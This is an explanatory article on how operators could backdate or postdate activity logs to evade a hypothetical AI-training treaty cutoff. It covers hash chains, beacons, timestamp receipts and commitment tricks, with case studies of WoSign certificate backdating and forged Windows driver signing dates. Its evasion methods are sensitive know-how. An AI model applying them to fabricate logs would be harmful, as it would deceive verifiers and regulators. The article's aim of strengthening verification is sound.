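# Trusted time sources and backdating of AI activity logs

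## Activity logs, clocks and a treaty cutoff date

An activity log is a computer system's record of its own actions, usually with a dated and timed entry for each one. Companies that run AI systems use these logs to trace faults, and lawmakers have begun to require them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems applies from 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Backdating an entry means giving it a date earlier than the true one, and postdating means giving it a later one. Someone may benefit from either when a rule treats the same act differently before and after a certain moment.

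A treaty limiting AI development would name a cutoff date, before which an activity is allowed or exempt and after which it is not. The operator, meaning the company or state body that runs a data centre, would write the activity log, and a verifier, such as another state or an international agency, would check it. The verifier would need a time source that the operator cannot manipulate.

No treaty of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its subjects include methods for testing models and a channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Donald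 Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. However, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Researchers have nonetheless worked out how states might check a stricter agreement, and their schemes rely heavily on records that operators keep. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as their model case. They describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. The verifier confirms a sample of the entries, for instance by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues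 that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking that declared uses of computing power were as described and checking that there were no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these checks. One consists of security features that make AI chips log traces of their own activity, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add an international registry of chip plants, chips and data centres.

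Much of this machinery does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to bypass the chip-based and device-based layers until research has advanced considerably, and Scher and Thiergart say a mutually trusted data centre would be hard to achieve. However well it is built, all of it depends on accurate dates, because a record can have the right total of chip-hours and still put some of them on the wrong side of the cutoff.

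### What the logs contain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as a mail client or a database, to carry out a task. Zhao gives an invented example of what an agent might log when it sends an email. The entry contains an identifier for the action, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission it relied on, and the time, 10:02:14 on 4 March 2026. An authorisation server recorded the user's approval three seconds earlier, and a mail gateway recorded the delivery one second later. The three records are consistent, which would be enough for many purposes, but the same firm runs all three machines.

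Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller entry with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information and environment behind it, the versions of the code, and any delegation from other agents. They deliberately leave out the model's chain of reasoning because its form varies between providers and it may be confidential. The entry also records the time of the event as ordinary metadata, along with a sequence number.

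A training job adjusts a model's parameters on a computer cluster over weeks or months. Its log typically lists the chips assigned to the job, the code and settings, and the data. It then records training progress step by step, crashes and restarts, and when the software stored a copy of the parameters (the "saved weights"). Scher and Thiergart envisage a verifier re-running part of the job, which requires the operator to report enough of this information to reproduce the work.

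### How later changes become detectable

Cryptographers have good tools for protecting a log against later editing, and all of them rely on hashes. A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a confidential file without revealing the file, and anyone who later sees the file can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed.

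A digital signature links data to its signer. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature from the data, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

A logging program can protect both the content and the order of entries with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its hash too, which breaks the link to entry 502. The forger therefore has to recompute every later hash in the log, and anyone who kept a copy of one of the original later hashes will notice the change.

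Checking a long chain link by link is slow, which is why large logs use Merkle trees. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet standard for public logs of website certificates, describes such a tree briefly: each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. Take eight entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$. The program hashes them in pairs to get $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$, hashes those in pairs to get $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and hashes these two together to get a single value, the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The verifier combines them with the hash of entry 3:

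$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. If the result equals the known root, entry 3 is in the log unaltered. Doubling the log adds only one more hash to the proof, so proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History (2026)* cites Crosby and Wallach, who needed about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Merkle trees also allow an efficient proof that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier one, and the IETF standard relies on this to keep certificate logs append-only.

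A log checkpoint is a signed summary of a log up to a given entry. In the format documented on pkg.go.dev, the Go programming language's package index, it contains little more than the number of entries, the root hash and a signature. Anyone who keeps a checkpoint can later detect a change to any entry it covers.

These methods do what their designers claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked their own recorder by editing, deleting and reordering entries and by showing different histories to different verifiers. With all protections on, it detected every attack, raised no false alarms and took about 48 microseconds per event. The workloads were synthetic, but the detection follows from the mathematics of hashing, so there is little reason to expect different results with real ones.

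### A consistent log with false dates

None of this establishes when the operator wrote the log. A hash function treats a date like any other string of characters, and computing a signature involves no clock. An operator who wants a false history can write all the entries in one sitting, date them however it likes, compute the chain and the tree over them, and sign a series of checkpoints with its own key. An ordinary processor computes more than a million short hashes a second, so the cryptographic work takes under a minute for a log of ten million entries. Every check described above will then succeed, because nobody has altered the log since the operator fabricated it.

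*Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that including the signing time in a signed message gives no assurance of that time unless there is a reason to trust its accuracy. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of an AI agent's run with signatures and a Merkle log, but concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect. Zhao notes that a log whose chain and signatures all verify may still have been rewritten if no independent party holds a checkpoint. Zhao also cites an experiment on a log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

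Most designs for tamper-evident logs assume an honest operator and an intruder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suppose that an attacker takes over the machine at some time $t_c$. They promise to expose changes to entries written before $t_c$, but say they cannot guarantee the truth of entries written afterwards. Under a treaty, the suspect is the operator, who has controlled the machine since before the first entry. This in effect puts $t_c$ before the first entry, so the promise covers only what has already left the operator's control.

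A remedy has to start from that exception. If the verifier received a checkpoint on 16 December, the entries under it existed by then, whatever dates the operator wrote in them, though showing when the events they describe took place requires further evidence. Some public logs already collect such outside confirmation. The specification *tlog cosignature* has an independent witness sign a log's checkpoint together with the time, to state that this is the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen by then. The date on the signature therefore depends on the witness's clock and honesty rather than on the operator's clock.

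### How a computer gets its time

Inside a computer, a quartz crystal vibrates at a nearly constant rate, a circuit counts the vibrations, and the operating system converts the count into a date and time. Temperature and age change the rate slightly. An error of 20 parts per million, common in cheap crystals, adds up to 1.7 seconds a day, so computers regularly correct their clocks against a more accurate one. Most do this over a network with the Network Time Protocol. The computer notes when it sends a request ($t_1$) and when the reply arrives ($t_4$), the time server reports when it received the request ($t_2$) and when it answered ($t_3$), and the computer estimates the error of its own clock as $\frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$. The estimate is exact only if the request and the reply took equally long to travel. Data centres that need more precision install receivers for GPS or a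 similar satellite system. The satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time, and a receiver in view of four of them can work out both its position and the time, the latter to well within a millionth of a second.

All these sources are meant to provide Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures computes from the atomic clocks of many national laboratories. Civil time zones are offsets from UTC. A treaty has to name the time scale as well as the date. Midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 2028 is 8 a.m. in Beijing and 4 p.m. on 31 December in San Francisco, so if the treaty didn't specify UTC, the two sides could disagree by sixteen hours about when the rule began.

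Engineers designed this system to correct drift, assuming that a computer's owner wants its clock to be right. But an administrator can set the clock to any date with one command, and a program that writes log entries can fill in a date without reading the clock.

### Why a treaty gives reasons to misdate

Drafters of a treaty on AI training would probably struggle to ban runs already under way, since a state with a half-finished run would have to discard months of computing to join. The natural compromise is to exempt existing runs. That exemption would make an early start date valuable, perhaps as valuable as the run itself, and an operator could obtain one by backdating a single event in its log.

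If the treaty also sets a date by which exempt runs must finish, an operator that overruns by two weeks has a reason to backdate its logs for those two weeks.

Compute budgets set for each period give operators a recurring motive to misdate work, either earlier or later. Suppose each operator may use 1e26 operations a quarter, and one operator uses 0.6e26 in the first quarter and 1.3e26 in the second. Recording 0.3e26 of April's work as March's brings both quarters within the limit. An operator that overspent in the first quarter and expects a quiet second one would postdate work instead. Either way, the six-month total is correct, so a verifier who only adds up chip-hours for the whole period will find nothing wrong.

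### The running example

The running example is a hypothetical treaty that forbids training runs of more than 1e26 FLOP begun after 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2028 and exempts runs begun earlier. FLOP means floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that make up training, and 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Scher and Thiergart point out that such limits have precedents in the EU AI Act and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked. Both used thresholds of computing power, and the American order used the 1e26 figure.

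Suppose an operator starts a run of 5e26 FLOP on 20 January 2028 and wants the log to show a start on 15 December 2027, 36 days earlier. If the cluster has 100,000 chips and each sustains 4e14 operations a second, the run takes about 145 days and ends in the middle of June. It passes 1e26 FLOP around 18 February, so the operator could begin in January planning a smaller run, extend it, and decide on the false date only weeks later.

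The operator might fabricate five weeks of training steps, but it would then have to account for 86.4 million chip-hours when the chips were idle or doing something else. Or it might add a single small opening entry dated 15 December, claim a pause over the holidays, and start the true record on 20 January. It could do either because it holds all the signing keys, it controls every clock in the building, and no outsider received a checkpoint of the log before the run began.

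## What a date in a log can prove

A verifier checking a date in a log has to know what the date refers to, because a single action by an AI agent has more than one.

### Event time, record time and receipt time

Suppose an agent in the operator's data centre submits a large training job to the cluster, and the chips begin work at 23:59:50 UTC on 31 December 2027, ten seconds before the cutoff in the running example. This is the event time. The logging program waits for the cluster's reply and writes its entry at 00:00:04 on 1 January, which is the record time. The program sends the verifier a log checkpoint every hour, and the next one arrives at 01:00:02 by the verifier's own clock, which is the receipt time. The job is exempt if the treaty uses the event time, and forbidden if it uses the record time or the receipt time.

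Faults can separate the three times much further. A machine that loses its network connection may hold its entries for days before sending them. Record time can also come before event time, because some programs log an action before taking it so that they can recover from a crash. The action may then happen late or not at all.

The verifier can measure only the receipt time, because the operator's machines supply the other two. But the operator cannot send an entry's hash before composing the entry, so record time never falls after receipt time, even if the operator is dishonest. The operator can instead send the hash to a timestamp authority, which signs it together with its arrival time, or record it in the Bitcoin blockchain.

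### Latest-time and earliest-time bounds

A latest-time bound is evidence, usually a receipt, that a record existed no later than a given moment. An earliest-time bound is evidence that someone made the record no earlier than a given moment. It usually comes from something in the record that nobody could have known before then. For example, a kidnapper's photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper cannot be older than the newspaper, although it may be much newer.

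Let $r$ be the moment when the operator really made a record and $d$ the date it claims. The evidence places $r$ between an earliest-time bound $E$ and a latest-time bound $L$, so $E \le r \le L$. An operator that backdates chooses a $d$ before $r$, and one that postdates chooses a $d$ after $r$. The bounds limit how far each can go:

$$\text{backdating: } r - d \le L - d \qquad\qquad \text{postdating: } d - r \le d - E$$

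If an entry is dated 09:00 on 15 December and the verifier received its hash at 10:00 that day, the operator could have backdated it by at most an hour. If the hash first arrived on 25 January, the limit is 41 days. Proof that the operator made the entry after 14 December would not lower that limit, because $E$ does not appear in the inequality for backdating.

A receipt doesn't help detect postdating. An operator that has exceeded its first-quarter compute budget could write an entry about March's work in March, date it 2 April and send the hash on that day. The receipt would be valid, and it would look the same if the entry had been written on 2 April. If every entry dated 2 April has to contain a value that nobody knew before that day, the entry written in March fails because it lacks that value.

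A careless forger can reveal that an entry is backdated. If an entry dated 15 December mentions a software version released on 10 January, it must have been written on or after 10 January. A verifier should look for such slips but cannot rely on them, since the forger decides what goes into the entry.

Both bounds apply to the record and don't by themselves date the event it describes. The operator in the budget example could do the work in March and write an entry about it in April that includes an April value. The bound on the entry would be correct, but the work would still have the wrong date. To date the work itself, the operator has to use the unknowable value as one of its inputs. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019) lists, among the uses of public random values, proving that a computation could not have started before a particular time. For a training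 run, the value could serve as the random seed.

### Random beacons

A random beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable random values at fixed times. If a record contains the value published at time $t$, and nobody could have known that value earlier, then whoever made the record finished it after $t$. Quoting a newspaper is a poor way to show that a computer log was finished after a given time, because editors and printers know the contents hours ahead and an outsider can guess some of the headlines.

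NIST has run a beacon since 2013. Once a minute it publishes a "pulse" containing 512 new random bits, which a forger would have one chance in $2^{512}$ of guessing. The beacon produces the bits by hashing together the output of at least two separate random number generators, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* mentions one that works by detecting photons. Each pulse also carries a number, a UTC time, a signature and the final value of the pulse before it, so the pulses form a hash chain and NIST cannot replace an old one without detection. The specification is still a draft, and NIST labels the current version of the service a beta.

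Under the rules that Kelsey and colleagues set out, such a beacon must not release a pulse before the time written in it, and must skip any pulse that is more than a quarter of a period late (15 seconds, for NIST). They call these rules "promises" because outsiders generally cannot check that the beacon's operators keep them.

Predicting NIST's values would require only one organisation, or perhaps one well-placed employee, to collude. Kelsey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Someone who controls the beacon's software could replace the random number generators with a counter encrypted under a secret key. The results would look random to the public, but an accomplice with the key could calculate the supposedly random part of every future pulse. Someone who controls only the clock and the database could make the clock run fast, so that the unaltered program produces a whole day of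 pulses in an hour, and then leak them from the database.

As a partial defence, the beacon can from time to time include the hash of an unpredictable value from an outside public source. Nobody can compute the pulses that contain this value before the source publishes it, which gives the beacon its own earliest-time bound. If the beacon took in a new outside value every day, even a corrupt operator could predict its output only about a day ahead.

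### A beacon with many operators

The other well-known beacon, drand, spreads trust over many organisations. The network belongs to a coalition of more than twenty, according to the League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*. Its quicknet service started on 23 August 2023 and publishes a value every 3 seconds (drand, 2023).

The members jointly hold a private key that none of them has ever seen whole. The idea behind this is that a straight line has a definite height at $x = 0$, which two points on the line reveal and one point does not. With a curve of higher degree, the number of points needed goes up. For a threshold of $t$ members, the key $s$ is the value at zero of a polynomial

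$$q(x) = s + a_1 x + \dots + a_{t-1} x^{t-1}$$

and member $i$ holds the point $q(i)$ as its share. Any $t$ shares determine $s$, and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. The members set this up together, each contributing a random secret, so that no founder ever knows the key.

In every round, each member signs the round number with its share of the key and broadcasts this partial signature. As drand's *Cryptography* explains, anyone who collects $t$ partial signatures can combine them into one full signature without assembling the key in one place. The random value is the hash of the full signature. This value is the same whichever $t$ members took part, because the signature depends only on the key and the message. A corrupt group therefore cannot choose the value, but if it has $t$ members it can know the value early.

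drand's *Concepts* says the threshold must be more than half of the computers in the network. There are 21, each run by a different organisation, so eleven would have to collude. Those eleven could compute values far in advance, because quicknet's members sign only the round number, and anyone can work out the number for any date. The first round of 2028 will be about number 45.8 million, and they could sign that number today. When the membership changes, drand issues new shares of the same key, so a large enough group of past members who had kept their old shares could also compute future values.

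After an outage, drand's members produce the missed rounds as quickly as they can. The delay doesn't invalidate an earliest-time bound. If the value scheduled for noon appears at one o'clock, it still shows that a record containing it was made after noon.

An operator can also put a NIST value and a drand value for the same moment into one record. The bound is then false only if each beacon leaked its value early, so a state that distrusts one of them should still be able to accept it. Kelsey and colleagues also describe how to merge the output of two beacons into one random number that a single dishonest beacon cannot control. This matters for drawing samples but is unnecessary for dating a record.

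This collusion would help an operator only to postdate an entry. To backdate one, a forger needs a past value, and every past value is public. Kelsey and colleagues require a beacon to keep all its earlier pulses available. The operator in the running example, forging its opening entry on 20 January, can download the pulse for 09:00 on 15 December and paste it in, and NIST's signature on the pulse will verify. The pulse shows only that the entry was written after 09:00 on 15 December. That is true of an entry written 36 days later, so the pulse can't reveal the backdating.

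The same value is much more useful when the verifier promptly receives a hash of the entry. If the entry contains the pulse for 09:00 and the hash arrives at 09:05, the operator completed the entry within those five minutes.

### Two preregistered studies

Scientists already use both bounds for a purpose similar to that of a treaty. A researcher who preregisters a study fixes the plan before seeing any results, so readers can be confident that the hypotheses were not fitted to the data. Much like an operator, the researcher controls all the files and could benefit from misreporting the order of events.

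*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured how often errors that authorities had corrected, for example in EU laws, survive in text used to train language models. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the method and the expected outcome, hashed the file and anchored the hash in a Bitcoin block, which proves that the plan existed by the time of that block. In three steps, however, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

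The bound in those three steps is valid, but it doesn't show that the plan was older than the results, as Gracia needed it to. A plan written ten minutes after the results could have reached the same block. A possible innocent explanation is that the files were waiting for a block, since Bitcoin adds one only about every ten minutes. Gracia reports the problem and concedes that the order in these steps rests on the study's own logs. Waiting for the block before starting would have avoided the problem.

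The other steps have a weaker version of the same gap. In those steps, the block came before the first results, but Gracia describes no outside evidence of when the results appeared, so a sceptic could still ask whether they were older than the logs show. Gracia also admits making some of the predictions when part of the result was already known, which a timestamp on the plan would not reveal.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, closed most of this gap with a beacon. The experiment compared two ways of presenting a psychological theory to a language model that had to turn it into a program. Panossian timestamped the complete plan, which named a NIST beacon pulse 120 minutes in the future. When that pulse appeared, the experiment's software hashed its value together with the plan's hash. The first 16 bits of the result decided which presentation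 went where, and the other 240 set details such as the order of the requests and the identifiers in them.

The timestamp shows that the plan existed before the pulse, and the recorded requests contain material that nobody could have known before the pulse. The evidence that the plan came before the experiment therefore depends on the timestamp and on NIST. The 240 extra bits matter because 16 bits allow only 65,536 combinations, and someone could have prepared for many of them. Panossian could still have run unreported trials before fixing the plan, and a timestamp on the final version would not reveal them.

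### A false statement received on time

On 15 December 2027 the operator sends the verifier the hash of an entry that reads "Training run A began today". The entry contains that morning's beacon value and the hash arrives within a minute, so the entry must have been written that day. But no chips are running. The operator starts the run on 20 January and cites the December entry as evidence of the start date.

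The evidence proves only that the operator made this statement on 15 December. No time source can prove more, because a timestamp authority or verifier that receives a hash gets only 32 bytes and cannot tell from them what happened in the data centre. An entry is better evidence of an event when it contains something that only the event could have produced. A plan or declaration of intent produces nothing of this kind, but for a training run it might be the hash of the weights saved after a week of training, which the verifier could later check by re-running part of the job, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

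### Many commitments and one disclosure

The operator might also send the verifier many hashes in December, each committing it to a different claim about the model it is training. One is for a model trained with 2e26 FLOP on data set X, another for 5e26 FLOP on data set Y, and so on for every project it might want to pursue. In June it opens only the commitment that matches what it went on to do. The record it shows is authentic and did exist before the cutoff. Swindlers have long used the same method to fake predictions, by writing down every possible outcome of a race and later producing the right one.

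A Merkle tree makes this easy. A declaration with ten blanks and four plausible answers for each has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ versions. An ordinary computer can hash them all into one tree in a few seconds, and the operator needs a receipt only for the root. Later, the operator shows whichever version suits it, along with the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that connect that version to the root. A verifier can't tell from those hashes whether the neighbouring branches hold a million other versions of the declaration or ordinary log entries.

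The trick works only for statements short enough that an operator can prepare every possible version in advance. No operator can do this for five weeks of training results, because there are far too many possible versions and each would require the computation that the operator is pretending to have done. The trick does threaten the paperwork on which an exemption might depend, such as statements of a run's size, purpose and intended end.

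The choice of a beacon value leaves the same room for manipulation. NIST publishes 1,440 values a day, so someone who can choose among them after a random draw can expect to find one that produces a thousand-to-one result. Kelsey and colleagues therefore advise users to announce in advance the time of the value they will use. They advise users who can't do that to take the value for noon UTC, preferably on the first of the month.

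Two rules together would deal with the problem. Under the first, a commitment counts only if it is an entry in the operator's one official log, with every entry numbered and the total recorded at every checkpoint. The operator then can't use hashes it has deposited elsewhere, and the verifier knows exactly how many commitments exist. With numbering alone, the operator could still fill entries 5,001 to 6,000 with a thousand different declarations and open only entry 5,417.

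The second rule requires the operator to open every commitment by a set date and treats any unopened commitment as a violation. The operator would then have to show all thousand declarations, and the treaty could provide that contradictory declarations cancel each other. The rule has to cover everything a hash commits to, so if entry 5,001 turns out to be the root of a private tree, the operator must produce the whole tree.

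Panossian's study shows why the two rules are needed together. Panossian discloses three earlier sealed plans, abandoned before the one that led to the experiment, and that final plan allowed no second draw if the assignment turned out badly. This is good practice, but readers have to take the number three on trust, because without a numbered log they would not know to look for a fourth abandoned plan.

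Opening all the entries in a log of ten million routine ones is impractical, and operators would resist showing that much. The verifier could instead inspect a random sample, selected using a beacon value published after the entries were fixed so that neither side could influence the choice. If one entry in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent, of including at least one false entry. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a single false declaration among ten million entries. Declarations that support a claim to exemption are few and valuable enough that the operator should have to open all of them.

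### A true record first shown months later

Suppose an operator began its run on 15 December, kept an honest log and sent nothing to anyone until 10 March. The verifier can then be sure only that every entry existed by 10 March. A forger who invented the whole log on 9 March could offer the same evidence, so the verifier can't tell the two logs apart by their dates. It has to accept both or reject both, unless it finds other evidence of what the chips were doing in December.

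An operator can avoid this without disclosing its plans early. If the verifier receives the hash in December and sees the record itself in March, the hash still shows that the record was written no later than December. However, a verifier may be able to guess a short record from its hash. If the verifier suspects that the record is a declaration with ten blanks and four possible answers for each, it can hash all 1,048,576 versions in about a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, operators usually add a long random number to the record before hashing it and reveal the number with the record. Guessing then becomes impractical, and the operator is still bound to the version it chose.

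## Past cutoff dates evaded with false dates

People have evaded rules with false dates before, and in the clearest case the proof came from public logs that engineers had built for another purpose.

### Website certificates after the SHA-1 ban

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. It is signed by a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls the site, and browsers accept only authorities on the browser maker's list. Many authorities once used the hash function SHA-1 when signing. Cryptographers expected someone to soon construct two certificates with the same SHA-1 hash, so that a signature on one would also be valid for the other. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates starting on 1 January 2016.

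Browsers enforced the ban on new SHA-1 certificates by checking each certificate's "notBefore" date, which marks the start of its validity. The issuing authority writes that date itself. Some website owners still wanted SHA-1 because old devices did not support its replacement, so an authority willing to backdate certificates to December 2015 could keep issuing them after its competitors had stopped.

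WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, evaded a cutoff date by backdating certificates. In June 2016 a security tester, Christiaan Ottow, requested a certificate through a service run by StartCom, an authority that WoSign had bought without telling browser makers. He received a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015. In *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*, Wilson asked WoSign for an explanation on behalf of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, answered that the testers had found a disused setting and that nobody else had obtained a certificate through it.

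Mozilla used Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs whose Merkle trees the IETF standard describes, to disprove the suggestion that the problem ended there. An authority can send a draft certificate to such a log before signing the final version. The log returns a signed timestamp showing when it received the draft, according to its own clock, and the authority copies this timestamp into the certificate. Like a beacon value, the timestamp gives an earliest possible time, in this case for when the authority could have signed the final certificate.

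The certificate for my.xbniao.com has a notBefore date of 20 December 2015, 07:48:31 UTC, but contains a timestamp of 18 January 2016, 05:33:21 UTC. WoSign therefore signed it almost 29 days after its notBefore date, during the ban. Mozilla found two more certificates with notBefore dates in December and timestamps in January.

Only those three contained proof that WoSign had broken the ban. However, all three expired at the same moment and had start times that fell on 20 December in China. Mozilla searched for other certificates with this pattern and counted 62 in total. Another three of the 62 contained stamps from 31 December, which proved that WoSign had backdated them by eleven days but not whether it had signed them before midnight. For most of the others, the pattern was Mozilla's only evidence.

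Markham (2016) reported in *WoSign* that the company eventually admitted issuing 64 backdated SHA-1 certificates, some deliberately through a pathway created for the purpose and others because bugs had triggered that pathway. Wang had personally approved StartCom's backdated certificate issuance for tyro.com, and the parent company announced that it would remove him as chief executive. According to Mozilla, representatives of both WoSign and StartCom had denied the backdating until there was enough evidence to prove it.

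The timestamps showing that the dates were false had been in the certificates since January. But Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, writes that Google and Mozilla's joint investigation began with a complaint about an unrelated certificate on 17 August. A treaty verifier would need to compare declared dates with receipts routinely, because such evidence is useless until someone checks it.

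### The browser makers' own cutoff dates

The browser makers now had to choose a cutoff date of their own, because rejecting every WoSign certificate at once would have disrupted many websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. WoSign (2016) counted 101,485 certificates issued in 2015 and another 94,073 up to 4 July 2016.

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from the two authorities with a notBefore date after 21 October 2016. WoSign had already falsified notBefore dates, so it could evade the cutoff the same way. Critics pointed out this weakness, according to The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign*, but many people thought there were too many existing certificates to list individually. Mozilla instead threatened to revoke its trust in the affected authorities immediately and permanently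 if it discovered more backdating to get around the cutoff. It also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong.

Google chose the same cutoff date for its Chrome browser, but Chrome would accept a certificate with an earlier date only if it complied with Google's Certificate Transparency policy or belonged to a limited set of known customers.

Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS* says that Apple products continued to trust one group of WoSign certificates only if the certificates had appeared in public logs by 19 September 2016. WoSign could not evade this rule with a false date, because the rule depended on when someone else had the certificate. For its wider block on WoSign and StartCom, Apple used the notBefore date, with a cutoff of 1 December.

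The treaty in the running example could follow either approach. If it exempts every run that the operator's log dates to 2027, it repeats Mozilla's rule and depends on the threat of punishment. If it exempts only runs whose records the verifier held by the cutoff, it follows Apple's first rule. This would be harder on an honest operator that forgot to send its records, just as Apple's rule was harder on websites whose certificates nobody had logged.

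WoSign later published its certificates from the first half of 2016 in bulk, but that was too late to show which day in January each one had been signed. Mozilla's terms for readmission, set out by Kathleen Wilson, required every new certificate to carry timestamps from at least one Google log and one other log that the certificate authority did not control. The second condition mattered because WoSign ran its own log.

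Both browser makers eventually ended the exemption for old certificates. Google announced the last step in *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017), and Mozilla scheduled the same step for January 2018 in *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017).

### New Windows drivers under an old exemption

A driver is a program that connects the operating system to a device such as a printer or a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the system, where a malicious one can disable security software and take over the computer. Starting with Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft therefore required developers to submit new kernel drivers to it for signing. To keep older hardware working, it exempted drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 by an authority in an earlier programme.

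In 2023 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported that attackers had used the exemption to deploy thousands of malicious drivers that Microsoft had never checked. Other people used it for game cheats and pirated software. The attackers had obtained old certificates and their private keys, some from a 2015 leak at the surveillance company Hacking Team.

The issue dates in these certificates were true, but Microsoft had tied the exemption to the age of the certificate, not the age of the driver. Anyone who still had an old key could sign a driver written in 2022, and it would count as old. A treaty could have the same loophole if it exempted all runs in any project registered before the cutoff, because an operator could keep starting new runs under the old registration.

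Many of the certificates had expired, so the attackers also needed a false signing date from when they were valid. Windows could not simply reject expired certificates, because customers would expect a device to work in 2020 even if the manufacturer had signed its driver in 2014 with a certificate that expired in 2015. Such a driver's validity depends on whether the manufacturer signed it before the certificate expired. A timestamp authority can independently confirm the signing date, but Windows loaded the attackers' drivers even though no trustworthy third party had confirmed theirs.

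Talos identified many of the forgeries from traces the forging software had left in the signatures. It also recommends comparing the signing date with the driver's compilation date, but warns that a forger can alter that date to match. Microsoft responded by blocking the certificates Talos had reported, but this did not affect other leaked certificates. Klopsch's *Attack tool update impairs Windows computers* describes forged signing dates on a driver that ransomware gangs were still using in 2024.

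Microsoft has since withdrawn the general exemption. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, announced that from the April 2026 update, recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server would by default load only drivers that Microsoft had certified and older drivers on an explicit list of reputable products. A signing date or an old certificate is not enough to get a driver onto that list.

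The change does not yet protect every computer. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that each machine first goes through an evaluation period of at least 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server). If the machine loads a driver that the policy would block, the count starts again, and the driver keeps working meanwhile. A machine that regularly uses such a driver can therefore remain in evaluation indefinitely. Microsoft took almost ten years to make this change, largely because many people depended on the exemption for legitimate reasons.

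### Stock options with a convenient date

American companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Companies usually set this price at the market price on the grant date, for accounting and tax reasons. Suppose a share cost 20 dollars on 3 June and 30 dollars on 1 July. A company that grants 100,000 options on 1 July but dates them 3 June gives the executive an immediate paper gain of a million dollars, while its accounts show options with no built-in profit.

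This case is useful, although it involved no cutoff date, because a change in the law showed what happens when outsiders receive records sooner. Until August 2002, executives could often wait to report a grant until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so a grant made at the start of the year could stay unreported for more than thirteen months. From 29 August 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required a report within two business days.

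Economists had already noticed that share prices tended to fall before the recorded grant dates of executives' stock options and rise afterwards. One explanation was that executives arranged grants just before good news. In a 2005 study, Erik Lie found that even the part of the price movement due to the overall market followed this pattern. Executives could have achieved this only by predicting the market or by choosing the dates in hindsight.

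Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the new deadline to test whether foresight or backdating explained the price pattern. An executive who can foresee good news profits from it however soon the report is due, but backdating requires time between the chosen date and the report. A short deadline should therefore shrink the pattern only if backdating had caused it.

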